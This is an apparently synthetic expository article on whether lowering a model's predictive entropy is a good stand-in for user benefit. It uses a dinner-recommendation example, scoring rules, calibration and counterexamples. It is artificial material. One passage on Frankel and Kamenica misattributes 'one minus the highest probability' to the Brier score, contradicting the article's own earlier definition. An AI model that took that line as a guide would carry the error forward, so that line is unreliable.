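# Predictive entropy reduction as a stand-in for user utility

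## What is being measured, and what it is meant to stand for

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a model is about something it has to predict, such as the answer to a question or the web page a searcher is after. Systems that personalise answers, retrieve documents or ask clarifying questions often use it to choose which extra information to bring in before they respond, picking whatever leaves the model least uncertain. Designers who use it this way assume that a less uncertain model serves its user better. They optimise entropy as a surrogate for the benefit to the user, which is much harder to measure.

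### Entropy and information gain

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a dinner suggestion, and the assistant can offer mushroom risotto, vegetable curry, roast chicken or grilled salmon. The person has a single favorite among these tonight, and the model behind the assistant gives each dish a probability of one quarter. These four probabilities are the model's predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outputs, answers or user intents based on the information it has. The dish the person wants is the target, the unknown thing that the probabilities describe. Now the assistant learns that the person is vegetarian. This fact is context, which means anything added to the request before the model responds. It rules out the chicken and the salmon, so the model now gives the risotto and the curry a probability of one half each.

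Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the usual measure of such a change. For a target T with possible values t, the entropy is

H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂ (1/p(t)).

The term log₂ (1/p(t)) is large for improbable values and zero for a value with probability 1, so *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes entropy as how surprising an event is on average. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely dishes, 1 bit for two, and zero when one dish has all the probability. It can also fall even when no option is ruled out. If the model gave the four dishes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would be 1.75 bits, because the model leans towards one of them.

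An assistant that is still deciding whether to ask "Are you vegetarian?" cannot know which answer will come, so it has to average. Write C for the context and c for a particular thing it might turn out to say. The conditional entropy weights the entropy left by each possible c by the probability of that c:

H(T | C) = Σ p(c) H(T | C = c).

Information gain is the expected reduction in entropy, H(T) − H(T | C). If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and, for simplicity, every meat-eater wants the chicken or the salmon, each answer leaves 1 bit of entropy, so the question's information gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on teaching large language models (LLMs) to gather information, credits Dennis Lindley with proposing this quantity in 1956 as a way to choose between experiments.

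The same gain can also be written as the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if one knew the target. The subtraction matters because an unpredictable answer is informative only when it depends on the target. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, a method for choosing questions by information gain, illustrate this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is very hard to predict, with 0.89 bits of entropy in their illustrative figures. But 0.88 of those bits would remain even if one knew who the person was, so the question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits.

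Information gain is an average reduction in entropy, so a single piece of context can still increase entropy. *The Physics of Information* gives the example of a lost key that is in a coat pocket with probability 0.9 and otherwise equally likely to be in any of a hundred other places. The entropy of the key's location starts at about 1.13 bits. Looking in the pocket reduces it to 0.66 bits on average, but if the pocket is empty, it rises to 6.64 bits. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) uses separate names for the expected entropy and the entropy after one observation because the first never exceeds the original entropy, while the second can be higher or lower.

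A remark can raise the model's entropy and still be useful to an assistant. If a user who regularly eats risotto says, "Not risotto tonight," the model becomes less certain, but the remark is very useful because the assistant was about to suggest risotto. A system that chooses which question to ask averages over the possible answers, but one that already holds several retrieved passages and keeps the one that leaves the lowest entropy is comparing single cases, where the guarantee about averages does not apply.

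### Wording, meaning and what the user wants

The dinner example clearly defines what is being predicted. A language model, however, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities it supplies most directly are for exact strings. "Try the risotto" and "Risotto would be nice" are different strings with the same content. Shannon could ignore meaning, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem," because a telegraph has to reproduce the message whatever it means. An assistant's usefulness, however, depends mostly on what its text means.

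*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over strings is 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. This is the semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over meanings. To estimate it for real output, Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers and use a separate language model to check whether, given the question, each answer in a pair implies the other. They group the answers that do, sum the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups. When they labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the automatic check agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of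 questions and 95.5% on another.

Later work found problems with that check. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested an entailment model of this kind on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29. General-purpose sentence encoders, a common alternative, make the opposite error. They scored contradictory answers at 0.91 because the rest of the sentence matched. Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison model to focus on the fact in question, and it improved existing uncertainty measures in 120 of 126 test settings. Published semantic entropies therefore include some error from the grouping step, and a context could lower them slightly just by making answers more uniform in length.

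Even when a model's answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy measures only how much they vary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used the method to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Sebastian Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the work (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." A model that answers "London" every time has a semantic entropy of zero, even when that answer is wrong.

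A model can also be uncertain about what the user wants, even when it knows the facts. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, discuss the question "Who wins at the end of Friday Night Lights?", which might concern the film, the book or the television series. A model could know all three endings and still not know which to give. A question about an obscure person may have only one reading but leave the model guessing at the answer. The model's answers may vary equally in both cases, though a clarifying question helps in the first and wastes the user's time in the second. To try to separate ambiguity from ignorance, Zhang and Choi simulate several exchanges between user and assistant and estimate the entropy over the user's possible intents.

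In *CLAIM* (2026), a system for deciding when to ask for clarification, several language models answer the user's request. The system groups their answers by meaning and treats low entropy across the groups as a sign that the request is well specified. This inference is reasonable if the models would have disagreed about an ambiguous request, but it fails when they all default to the same interpretation. For example, if a user asks how a story ends and means the book, but every model answers about the television series, the answers will agree and the user will get the wrong ending.

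Choudhury and colleagues note that the target of information gain may be a user's preferences, the answer to a question or a desired piece of content, and the formula is the same for each. Someone therefore has to decide which entropy is worth reducing, and much of the evidence on whether entropy tracks benefit depends on that decision.

### Calibration

Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities, so it can't show whether those probabilities are wrong. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose that on 100 evenings the dinner assistant narrows the choice to two dishes and gives one of them a probability of 80%. If people want that dish on about 80 of those evenings, the model is calibrated in these cases. If they want it on only 60, the model is overconfident. Its distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the observed 60–40 split has an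 entropy of 0.97 bits, so the reported uncertainty is a quarter of a bit too low.

A calibrated model can still be uninformative. An assistant that gives each of four dishes a 25% probability every evening is calibrated if people want each dish a quarter of the time, but its predictions are useless for choosing dinner. Low entropy is valuable when the model's confidence is justified. With language models, it may not be. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models they used typically put far too much probability on a few hypotheses, even with careful prompting.

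### What the user gets

User utility is how good the response is for the user, net of costs such as answering questions or disclosing data. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, write it in about the simplest way possible. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about the output. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong, and the user's utility is

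U = n − k − B.

With ten preferences, three questions and two wrong guesses, utility is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. With no questions and four wrong guesses, it is 6. The questions in the first case lowered the model's entropy about the user and produced a more accurate result, but left the user worse off. The example assumes for simplicity that a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does, and the empirical work also covers other ratios. But if questions lower utility at all, the best-informed assistant and the most useful one can differ.

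*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that an answer of little immediate value can make a useful follow-up question possible, so a question's value depends on the rest of the conversation as well as on the next response.

How good a response is by some outside measure can also differ from how much the user benefits from it. For an assistant, experienced utility is the benefit that users report or show in their behaviour. The term comes from Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997). Their paper, *Back to Bentham*, uses it more narrowly for the pleasure and pain people feel, and contrasts it with decision utility, which economists infer from choices. In the paper's example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning and is indifferent between the two, so his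 choices don't reflect the pain.

Reports given after an experience can also be distorted. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. Ratings and clicks are evidence about experienced utility, but they need the same scrutiny as any other measure.

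### The surrogate claim

The claim is that, of two pieces of context, the one that leaves lower entropy leads to the better response for the user. In symbols, if H(T | C = a) is less than H(T | C = b), then the model's response after seeing a has higher user utility than its response after seeing b. For questions the assistant has not yet asked, the claim uses expected entropy and expected utility instead. The claim holds in the dinner example. An assistant that learns the person is vegetarian suggests the right dish half the time, while one that learns something irrelevant, and so stays at 2 bits, is right a quarter of the time.

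Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, build the claim into a definition. They consider a search engine that predicts which page a searcher will visit, X, from a query Q and a set A of personal attributes such as location or search history. The utility of the attributes is

U(A) = H(X | Q) − H(X | Q, A),

the information gain itself. From this they subtract a privacy cost, multiplied by a conversion factor, and look for the set of attributes with the highest balance.

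Subtracting a privacy cost from entropy reduction requires a stronger assumption than the surrogate claim does. A designer choosing between two attributes with the same privacy cost only needs entropy reduction to rank them correctly. But deciding whether an attribute is worth its privacy cost requires a bit to be worth about the same wherever it comes from. Krause and Horvitz reject that assumption for privacy, because learning a searcher's gender removes one bit of anonymity whether there were a billion possible searchers or two, but identifies the searcher only in the second case. For utility, they think halving the number of candidate pages is a large gain regardless of how many there were. That is doubtful for an assistant that gets one guess. Gaining one bit by going from 1,024 equally likely options to 512 improves its chance of being right by about a tenth of a percentage point, while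 gaining one bit by going from two options to one improves it by fifty points.

Work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system adds retrieved documents to the model's prompt, often treats uncertainty as a stand-in for correctness, which is narrower than utility. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, adopt this as a working hypothesis. They say uncertainty should fall when a trustworthy document supports the model's answer, and rise when the document contradicts an answer that the model keeps. Whether measured uncertainty behaves this way has to be tested.

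Entropy reduction is attractive as a stand-in for user utility because it can be computed from the model alone, before anyone reads the response. User utility becomes known only afterwards, and often not even then. Kuhn and colleagues stress that semantic entropy needs no labelled answers and no further training. Choudhury and colleagues stress that expected information gain depends only on the underlying model, so a system can recompute it after every turn of a conversation. A designer who trusts the stand-in can rank many possible questions or passages without asking users to evaluate them.

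This independence from users is also a weakness, because a number computed from the model inherits the model's errors. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), which is about choosing survey questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty, acknowledges that the starting probabilities in such systems are rarely exact. It still defends the approach by appealing to strictly proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting the true probabilities and are the starting point of the mathematical case for the surrogate.

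## When lower entropy is higher expected utility: theorems on scoring rules

The surrogate claim has a proof for one kind of response, a probability forecast judged by the right scoring rule. A scoring rule turns a forecast into a number once the outcome is known. Suppose the dinner assistant announces probabilities instead of suggesting a dish, and loses points according to what the person turns out to want. Write S(p, t) for the points it loses when it announces the distribution p and the person wants t. An assistant that believes the probabilities are q can expect to lose

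S(p, q) = Σ q(t) S(p, t)

by announcing p. The rule is proper if no announcement has a lower expected loss than the honest one, p = q. It is strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher expected loss.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are improper. Suppose the assistant loses 1 minus the probability it gave to the dish the person wants, and it believes the person wants risotto with probability 0.7 and curry with probability 0.3. If it reports those probabilities, it loses 0.3 when the person wants risotto and 0.7 when the person wants curry, which averages 0.42. If it claims to be certain of risotto, it loses nothing 70% of the time and a full point otherwise, which averages 0.3, so it does better by exaggerating its confidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this rule the linear score and warn against it.

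Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Log loss is log₂ (1/p(t)), the surprise at the true outcome t. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the outcome, counting the right dish as 1 and every other dish as 0. With the same 70/30 beliefs, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for honesty and 0.6 for claiming certainty. The expected log loss is 0.88 bits for honesty and infinite for claiming certainty, because the person may want the curry when the assistant has given it a probability of zero.

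Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with first stating the general condition clearly, in a 1956 paper.

### Each score has its own uncertainty measure

An honest forecaster still expects some loss, because the outcome is uncertain. This expected loss, H(p) = S(p, p), therefore measures how uncertain the forecast is, and every proper scoring rule has its own H.

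An honest 90/10 forecast has a log loss of 0.15 bits if the likelier dish is right and 3.32 bits if it is wrong. Its expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, which is the forecast's Shannon entropy. The Brier score of the same forecast is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in the first case and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 in the second, for an expected loss of 0.18. In general, the Brier score's uncertainty measure is 1 − Σ p(t)², which here is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

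Zero-one loss gives a third measure of uncertainty, which is one minus the highest probability in the forecast. The loss is one when the forecast's most likely option is wrong and zero otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same option get the same score.

| Honest forecast | Log loss (bits) | Brier score | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
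| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 removes 53% of the uncertainty by the first measure, 64% by the second and 80% by the third. All three agree on which of two forecasts is more uncertain when there are two options, but they can disagree when there are four dishes. A forecast of 50% for each of two dishes has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit and an expected Brier score of 0.5. A forecast of 70% for one dish and 10% for each of the others has a higher entropy, 1.36 bits, but a lower expected Brier score, 0.48. A forecaster would therefore prefer to hold the first forecast if judged by log loss and the second if judged by the Brier score.

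The same choice arises with language models. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, point out that researchers who report the entropy of a model's outputs usually assume log loss without saying so. Zero-one loss leads instead to a measure that depends only on the probability of the most likely output. Aichberger and colleagues approximated this measure from one generated answer instead of sampling many, and found that it detected errors at least as well as the established entropy measures.

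McCarthy, and later Leonard Savage in 1971, worked out how proper scores correspond to uncertainty measures when there are finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous general version. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when it comes from a concave uncertainty measure, and strictly proper exactly when that measure is strictly concave, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

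With two dishes, a plot of the uncertainty measure H(p) against p, the probability of risotto, shows why. The tangent at the announced probability gives the loss for each outcome: its height at p = 1 is the loss if the person wants risotto, and its height at p = 0 is the loss if they want curry. For the Brier score, H(p) = 2p(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the curve has height 0.18 and slope −1.6. The tangent there has height 0.02 at p = 1 and 1.62 at p = 0, which are the two losses calculated above. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected loss is the height of the tangent at q. Because H is concave, its curve never rises above its tangents, so that loss is at least H(q), the expected loss from honestly announcing q.

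The construction also extends beyond forecasts. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026), a paper on the value of observing and predicting for autonomous systems, credits Morris DeGroot with generalising entropy and information to arbitrary loss functions. For any decision, one can define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve with their present beliefs, and the value of information as the expected reduction in that loss. With log loss, these are Shannon entropy and information gain.

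### Why information gain can equal the value of information

If the assistant's response is a probability forecast for the target T, and log loss measures how badly the forecast serves the user, we can derive the value of a question in a few lines.

Before asking, the assistant's best response is to announce its actual probabilities p(t), because log loss is strictly proper. Its expected loss is H(T). If the answer turns out to be c, the best response becomes the updated distribution p(t | c), with expected loss H(T | C = c). Weighting the possible answers by their probabilities gives an expected loss of H(T | C) from asking first and responding afterwards. The expected improvement is therefore

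H(T) − H(T | C),

which is the information gain. Since utility here is just minus the loss, this is also the value of information.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves this equality for algorithms that can use resources to run computations before returning an answer. Each computation corresponds to a question. In the dinner example, asking whether the person is vegetarian lowers the expected log loss from 2 bits to 1, so the question's value and its information gain are both 1 bit. The same argument works for the Brier score if its own uncertainty measure replaces Shannon entropy. The question lowers that measure from 0.75 to 0.5, so it is worth 0.25.

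Tuisov calls this value myopic because it assumes the algorithm responds immediately after the next observation, and so leaves out the value of any follow-up.

Tuisov also proves that the value is never negative before costs, whatever the loss function. Whoever receives the answer can ignore it and respond as before, so choosing the best response afterwards cannot do worse on average. The proof assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly. Xu describes a driver who sees a truck brake in the next lane and changes lanes, without considering that the truck may be braking for a hidden car that is about to cut in. With Xu's numbers, this driver does slightly worse than one who never saw the truck.

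### The model's own entropy and its actual loss

So far the probabilities have been both the assistant's beliefs and the true frequencies. Now let q be the true distribution and p the model's. The model's expected log loss is

Σ q(t) log₂ (1/p(t)) = Σ q(t) log₂ (1/q(t)) + Σ q(t) log₂ (q(t)/p(t)).

The right-hand side comes from writing 1/p(t) as 1/q(t) times q(t)/p(t) and splitting the logarithm. Its first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest expected loss any forecast made from the same information can achieve. The second is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so log loss is strictly proper.

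The overconfident dinner assistant from the previous section said 80% when the frequency was 60%. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, but its actual expected loss is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 2.32 = 1.12 bits, made up of 0.97 bits of true entropy and 0.15 bits of KL divergence. A designer who uses the model's entropy as its expected loss therefore underestimates the loss by 0.4 bits.

The model computes its entropy by weighting each possible loss by its own probability p(t), while reality weights the same losses by q(t). The error in taking one for the other is

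Σ (q(t) − p(t)) log₂ (1/p(t)).

The model's entropy equals its expected log loss when the model is calibrated, so that p = q. The two are also trivially equal when the model gives every option the same probability, even if the true frequencies are lopsided, because its log loss is then the same whatever happens. For any other forecast with two options, they are equal only if the probabilities are right. With more options, the errors can also cancel by chance, but a designer has no reason to expect them to.

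The assistant's average log loss can equal its announced entropy even when it doesn't know everything about its users. Consider all the evenings on which it announces 80% risotto and 20% curry. Some users may be certain to want the risotto and others certain to want the curry, but as long as 80% of them want the risotto, the average log loss over those evenings is exactly the announced entropy. Better information could separate the two groups and lower the loss.

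Calibration must also hold after each piece of context. A passage might lower the model's own entropy by half a bit while adding a full bit of KL divergence, and the system would see only the drop in entropy. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, not that a particular model is close to that distribution.

The choice between strictly proper scores matters when models are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data one collects. Suppose 5% of diners have a nut allergy, and one model assigns it a probability of 0.1% while another assigns 20%. The first model is better by the Brier score, with an excess loss of 0.005 against 0.045. The second is better by log loss, with an excess of 0.14 bits against 0.21, because log loss heavily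 penalizes the first model for nearly ruling out an allergy that one diner in twenty has. A cook using nuts would probably prefer the log loss ranking, but because of the harm an allergic reaction does to the diner, which neither score takes into account.

### Which decisions have entropy behind them

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) ask which measures of uncertainty correspond to some decision. They call a measure valid if, for some set of possible actions and some utility function, it equals the expected utility a person loses by not knowing the truth. They show that a measure is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero at certainty.

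Frankel and Kamenica construct a decision problem that fits a given measure by having the decision-maker announce a probability distribution, then scoring it with the proper scoring rule for that measure. For Shannon entropy, this gives the log-loss forecasting problem above. They also mention that choosing a code to keep the average message short has the same measure.

This theorem justifies Shannon entropy as a measure of uncertainty, but it equally justifies the Brier score's measure, one minus the highest probability, and every other concave function that is zero at certainty. It shows that some decision-maker values information by entropy reduction. This is no evidence that a particular user does. Frankel and Kamenica also show that Shannon entropy can be the cost of uncertainty only in a decision problem where some mistake is infinitely bad, as ruling out the truth is under log loss.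 Most users therefore seem unlikely to value information this way, since their mistakes, such as choosing a disappointing dinner, are only finitely bad.

A decision with two actions shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a cook will leave out the coriander if the guest is more than 50% likely to dislike it. News that raises the cook's estimate of that probability from 49% to 90% changes the dish and is worth 0.4 in Frankel and Kamenica's units. News that raises it from 51% to 90% doesn't change the dish and is worth nothing, though entropy falls by almost the same amount.

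For yes-or-no questions, Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure is a weighted mixture of such two-action decisions, with different weights on different cutoffs. Equal weights on all cutoffs give the Brier score's measure. Shannon entropy comes from giving cutoff r a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at a cutoff of 50% and about 101 at a cutoff of 99%. The weights grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their total is infinite. An actual user deciding about coriander has one cutoff, but a designer who minimises entropy is therefore acting as if the assistant served users with every possible cutoff, and as if those who need near-certainty counted for far more than the rest.

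Frankel and Kamenica also explain how the remark in the previous section could raise the model's entropy and still be useful. They measure the value of a piece of news after it arrives, by how much worse the old decision is than the new one under the new beliefs. For log loss, this value is the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one, which is never negative.

Suppose the assistant gives risotto a probability of 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the curry, the chicken and the salmon. If the user says, "Not risotto tonight," the entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.58 bits. But the old forecast would now have an expected loss of 4.91 bits, so updating it reduces the expected loss by 3.32 bits. If the user instead confirms the risotto, the entropy falls to zero, but updating reduces the loss by only 0.15 bits because the assistant was already nearly sure.

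The two ways of counting agree on average. The expected fall in entropy is 0.63 − 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.47 bits, and the expected saving is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. Frankel and Kamenica prove that this holds for every valid measure of uncertainty when it is paired with the measure of news from the same decision problem. So a system choosing a question can use either expected entropy reduction or expected KL divergence and make the same choice. But a system that keeps whichever retrieved passage leaves the lowest entropy will favour a passage that confirms its current prediction over one that corrects it, even when log loss is what the user cares about.

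### Investors who fear ruin

Shannon entropy appears in one family of practical decisions in which nobody announces a forecast. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) studies people who can buy information about the state of the world before they invest. The investments satisfy a no-arbitrage condition, which here means that none of them has a positive expected profit under the investor's initial beliefs, so an investor who learns nothing does not invest. The investors are averse to ruin, meaning they refuse any investment with a positive probability of leaving them with nothing. They also do not become more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they get richer.

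The argument, which Cabrales and colleagues set out in full in a 2010 working paper, turns on an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. This investor's best plan is to spread the money over bets on the possible states in proportion to their updated probabilities. Information that reduces entropy by I bits on average then raises the expected base-2 logarithm of wealth by exactly I. An investor with wealth w will pay a price μ for the information only if

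I ≥ log₂ (w/(w − μ)).

One bit is therefore worth up to half the investor's wealth, and two bits are worth up to three quarters. For example, if two states are equally likely and a report reveals which one holds, the investor can pay half their wealth for the report and double the other half with a bet at fair odds, ending up with as much as they had at the start.

If the logarithmic investor turns down a report when every fair bet is available, so do all the other investors in the class, whatever bets they have. The price at which the whole class refuses a report depends only on the report's entropy reduction and on wealth. Cabrales and colleagues call one source more informative than another if all these investors reject the second at any price at which they all reject the first. Ranking sources by entropy reduction gives the same order.

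The definition ranks sources by unanimous rejection, that is, by the prices that nobody in the class would pay. This ranking holds regardless of wealth, preferences and investments. An individual investor can still prefer the source with the smaller entropy reduction, for instance when the only bet on offer depends on a fact that the other source leaves open.

The ranking also depends on the investor's prior beliefs. In an example with three states, one source separates the first two states perfectly and produces a random signal in the third. The other gives its first signal 30% of the time in the first state, never in the second, and always in the third. If the investor has ruled out the third state and thinks the other two equally likely, the first source is far better, gaining 1 bit compared with 0.17. If all three states are equally likely, the second source is slightly better, gaining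 0.69 bits compared with 0.67. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind can hold for all prior beliefs. In personalisation, this would mean that a designer cannot rank user attributes once and apply the ranking to everyone, since the order can change with the model's starting probabilities for each user.

### When everyone agrees

If one source of information is a noisy copy of another, the user does at least as well with the original in every decision, whatever their utility function. David Blackwell proved this in the early 1950s. Conversely, if every decision-maker would do at least as well with one source as with another in every decision, the second must be equivalent to a noisy copy of the first.

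To see why the first half holds, suppose one assistant asks the user whether they are vegetarian, and another relies on a profile that has the true answer flipped 10% of the time. The first assistant could flip the answer itself with a 10% chance and then do whatever the second would do, so it can do at least as well in any task. In the dinner example, the direct answer gains 1 bit and leads to the right dish 50% of the time. The noisy profile gains 0.53 bits and leads to the right dish 45% of the time. Entropy ranks the two correctly for any user, provided the assistant knows how unreliable the profile is and makes the best use of it.

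Adding a piece of context to what the assistant already has is another example, since the smaller set of facts is the larger set with something deleted. This is a second way to see that free information, well used, never lowers expected utility. But designers mostly use entropy to choose between different pieces of context, which Blackwell's ordering usually can't rank. Cabrales and colleagues compare two sources of information about three equally likely states. Source A reveals whether the third state holds, and source B almost reveals whether the first does. Someone who needs to identify the third state is right every time with A and 70% of the time with B. Someone who needs to identify the first state is right two thirds of the time with A and 29 times out of 30 with B. A reduces entropy more, by 0.92 bits against 0.79, but B is better for the person who needs to identify the first state.

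### Calibration matched to the stakes

A designer who knows the user's utility function can use calibrated probabilities to estimate utility directly rather than through entropy. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, works out what kind of calibration this takes. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if their sum equals the number of predicted events that happen. For example, ten forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on three of the ten days. If the predictions are calibrated within every group of cases in which the event would bring the same utility, and within every group in which its absence would, then the expected utilities sum to the exact total utility the user will receive.

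In Höltgen's example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day gives a loss of 1, and being caught in the rain without it gives a loss of 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%.

Suppose a person loses 3 if it rains when they have no umbrella and 1 if they carry one on a dry day. Over 100 days, the forecast is 10% on 40 days, when they leave the umbrella at home, and 50% on 60 days, when they take it. Their expected total loss is 40 × 0.3 + 60 × 0.5 = 42. If it rains on 4 of the 40 days and 30 of the 60, the actual loss is also 12 + 30 = 42. If it instead rains on 12 of the 40 and 22 of the 60, there are still 34 rainy days, so the forecasts are calibrated over the whole period, but the loss is 36 + 38 = 74. The forecasts were too low on the days without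 the umbrella and too high on the days with it. For the expected loss to match the actual loss, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on each group of days.

Höltgen shows that when it does hold for each of two policies, the one with the higher predicted utility also brings more actual utility. This requirement is strong when there are many policies to compare. Comparing every possible combination of umbrella decisions over the 100 days would require perfect forecasts.

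A forecaster who says 34% every day is also calibrated, but the person then carries the umbrella every day, for a total loss of 66. The more informative forecasts reduce the loss to 42. They also have lower average entropy, so in this example lower entropy goes with higher utility. But the reduction of 24 depends on the losses of 1 and 3 and the 25% cutoff they imply, and entropy doesn't take any of these into account.

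### The conditions for exactness

Picking the context with the greatest information gain is certain to give the user the highest expected utility when all of the following hold:

- The target is what the user's benefit depends on. Reducing uncertainty about a diner's taste in music does not count, unless it helps to predict the dish.
- The user's loss is log loss, apart from a change of scale or an added amount that the response cannot affect. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows that neither change alters which response is best. For any other loss, the designer needs the uncertainty measure that belongs to it.
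- The model's probabilities are calibrated after it sees the context, whichever context it sees.
- The model updates correctly and gives the best response its probabilities allow.
- The system averages over what the context might say, instead of comparing candidates it has already read.
- The candidates cost the user the same, or the system subtracts their costs in the same units as the loss.
- The system responds straight afterwards, so that no candidate has extra value from the follow-up questions it makes possible.

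These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a correct ranking. When one source is a noisy copy of the other, the second condition is not needed. For ruin-averse investors, logarithmic utility of wealth replaces log loss.

Appealing to strictly proper scoring rules, as *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* does, covers only a small part of this list. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. An honest forecaster can still be wrong, so calibration is a separate condition. The designer also chooses the scoring rule, while the user's utility function depends on what the user wants and how bad different mistakes would be for them. A model trained and evaluated with log loss may give excellent probabilities for what someone would like to eat, but its designer would still have to find out whether that person minds being asked.

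## When a calibrated or miscalibrated model breaks the link: counterexamples and bounds

Most people who ask an assistant for dinner advice want the name of a dish rather than a list of probabilities. For this reason, information gain can differ from the value of information. Even if an assistant has correct probabilities and updates them correctly, a question that removes most of its entropy may not improve its recommendation.

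### When only the top answer counts

Suppose the user benefits only if the assistant names the right dish, and any other dish is equally bad. This is zero-one loss, and the assistant's best response is the most probable dish. The value of a question is therefore the expected rise in the highest probability, which Tuisov derives as

Σ p(c) max p(t | c) − max p(t).

The sum runs over the possible answers c, and each maximum is over the possible targets t.

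Suppose an assistant predicts a 90% chance that a user wants the risotto and a 10% chance that they want the curry, and these match the true frequencies. It could ask, "Do you want something spicy?" Everyone who wants the curry would say yes, and so would one in nine of those who want the risotto. Out of 100 people, 80 would say no, all of whom want the risotto. Of the 20 who would say yes, 10 want the risotto and 10 want the curry.

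The answer makes the assistant certain of the risotto with probability 0.8 and leaves it at 50/50 between the risotto and the curry with probability 0.2. Entropy falls on average from 0.469 bits to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits, a drop of more than half. But the chance of naming the right dish is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before the question, because no answer makes the curry more likely than the risotto and the assistant can suggest the risotto in every case.

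When the user says yes, entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, as it should, because half of the people who give that answer want the curry. An assistant that ignored the answer and stayed at 90/10 would have an expected log loss of 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits, compared with 1 bit for an assistant that updates.

A less informative question can be more useful. Suppose the assistant instead asks, "Did you have rice for lunch?" Five people in 100 say yes, of whom four want the curry and one wants the risotto. Of the 95 who say no, 89 want the risotto and six want the curry. The information gain is 0.110 bits, well under half that of the spice question. But the assistant switches to the curry after a yes, so it is right on 4 + 89 = 93 evenings instead of 90. A yes raises entropy from 0.469 to 0.722 bits, and it is the only answer that changes the assistant's choice. A designer who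 ranked the two questions by information gain would choose the spice question.

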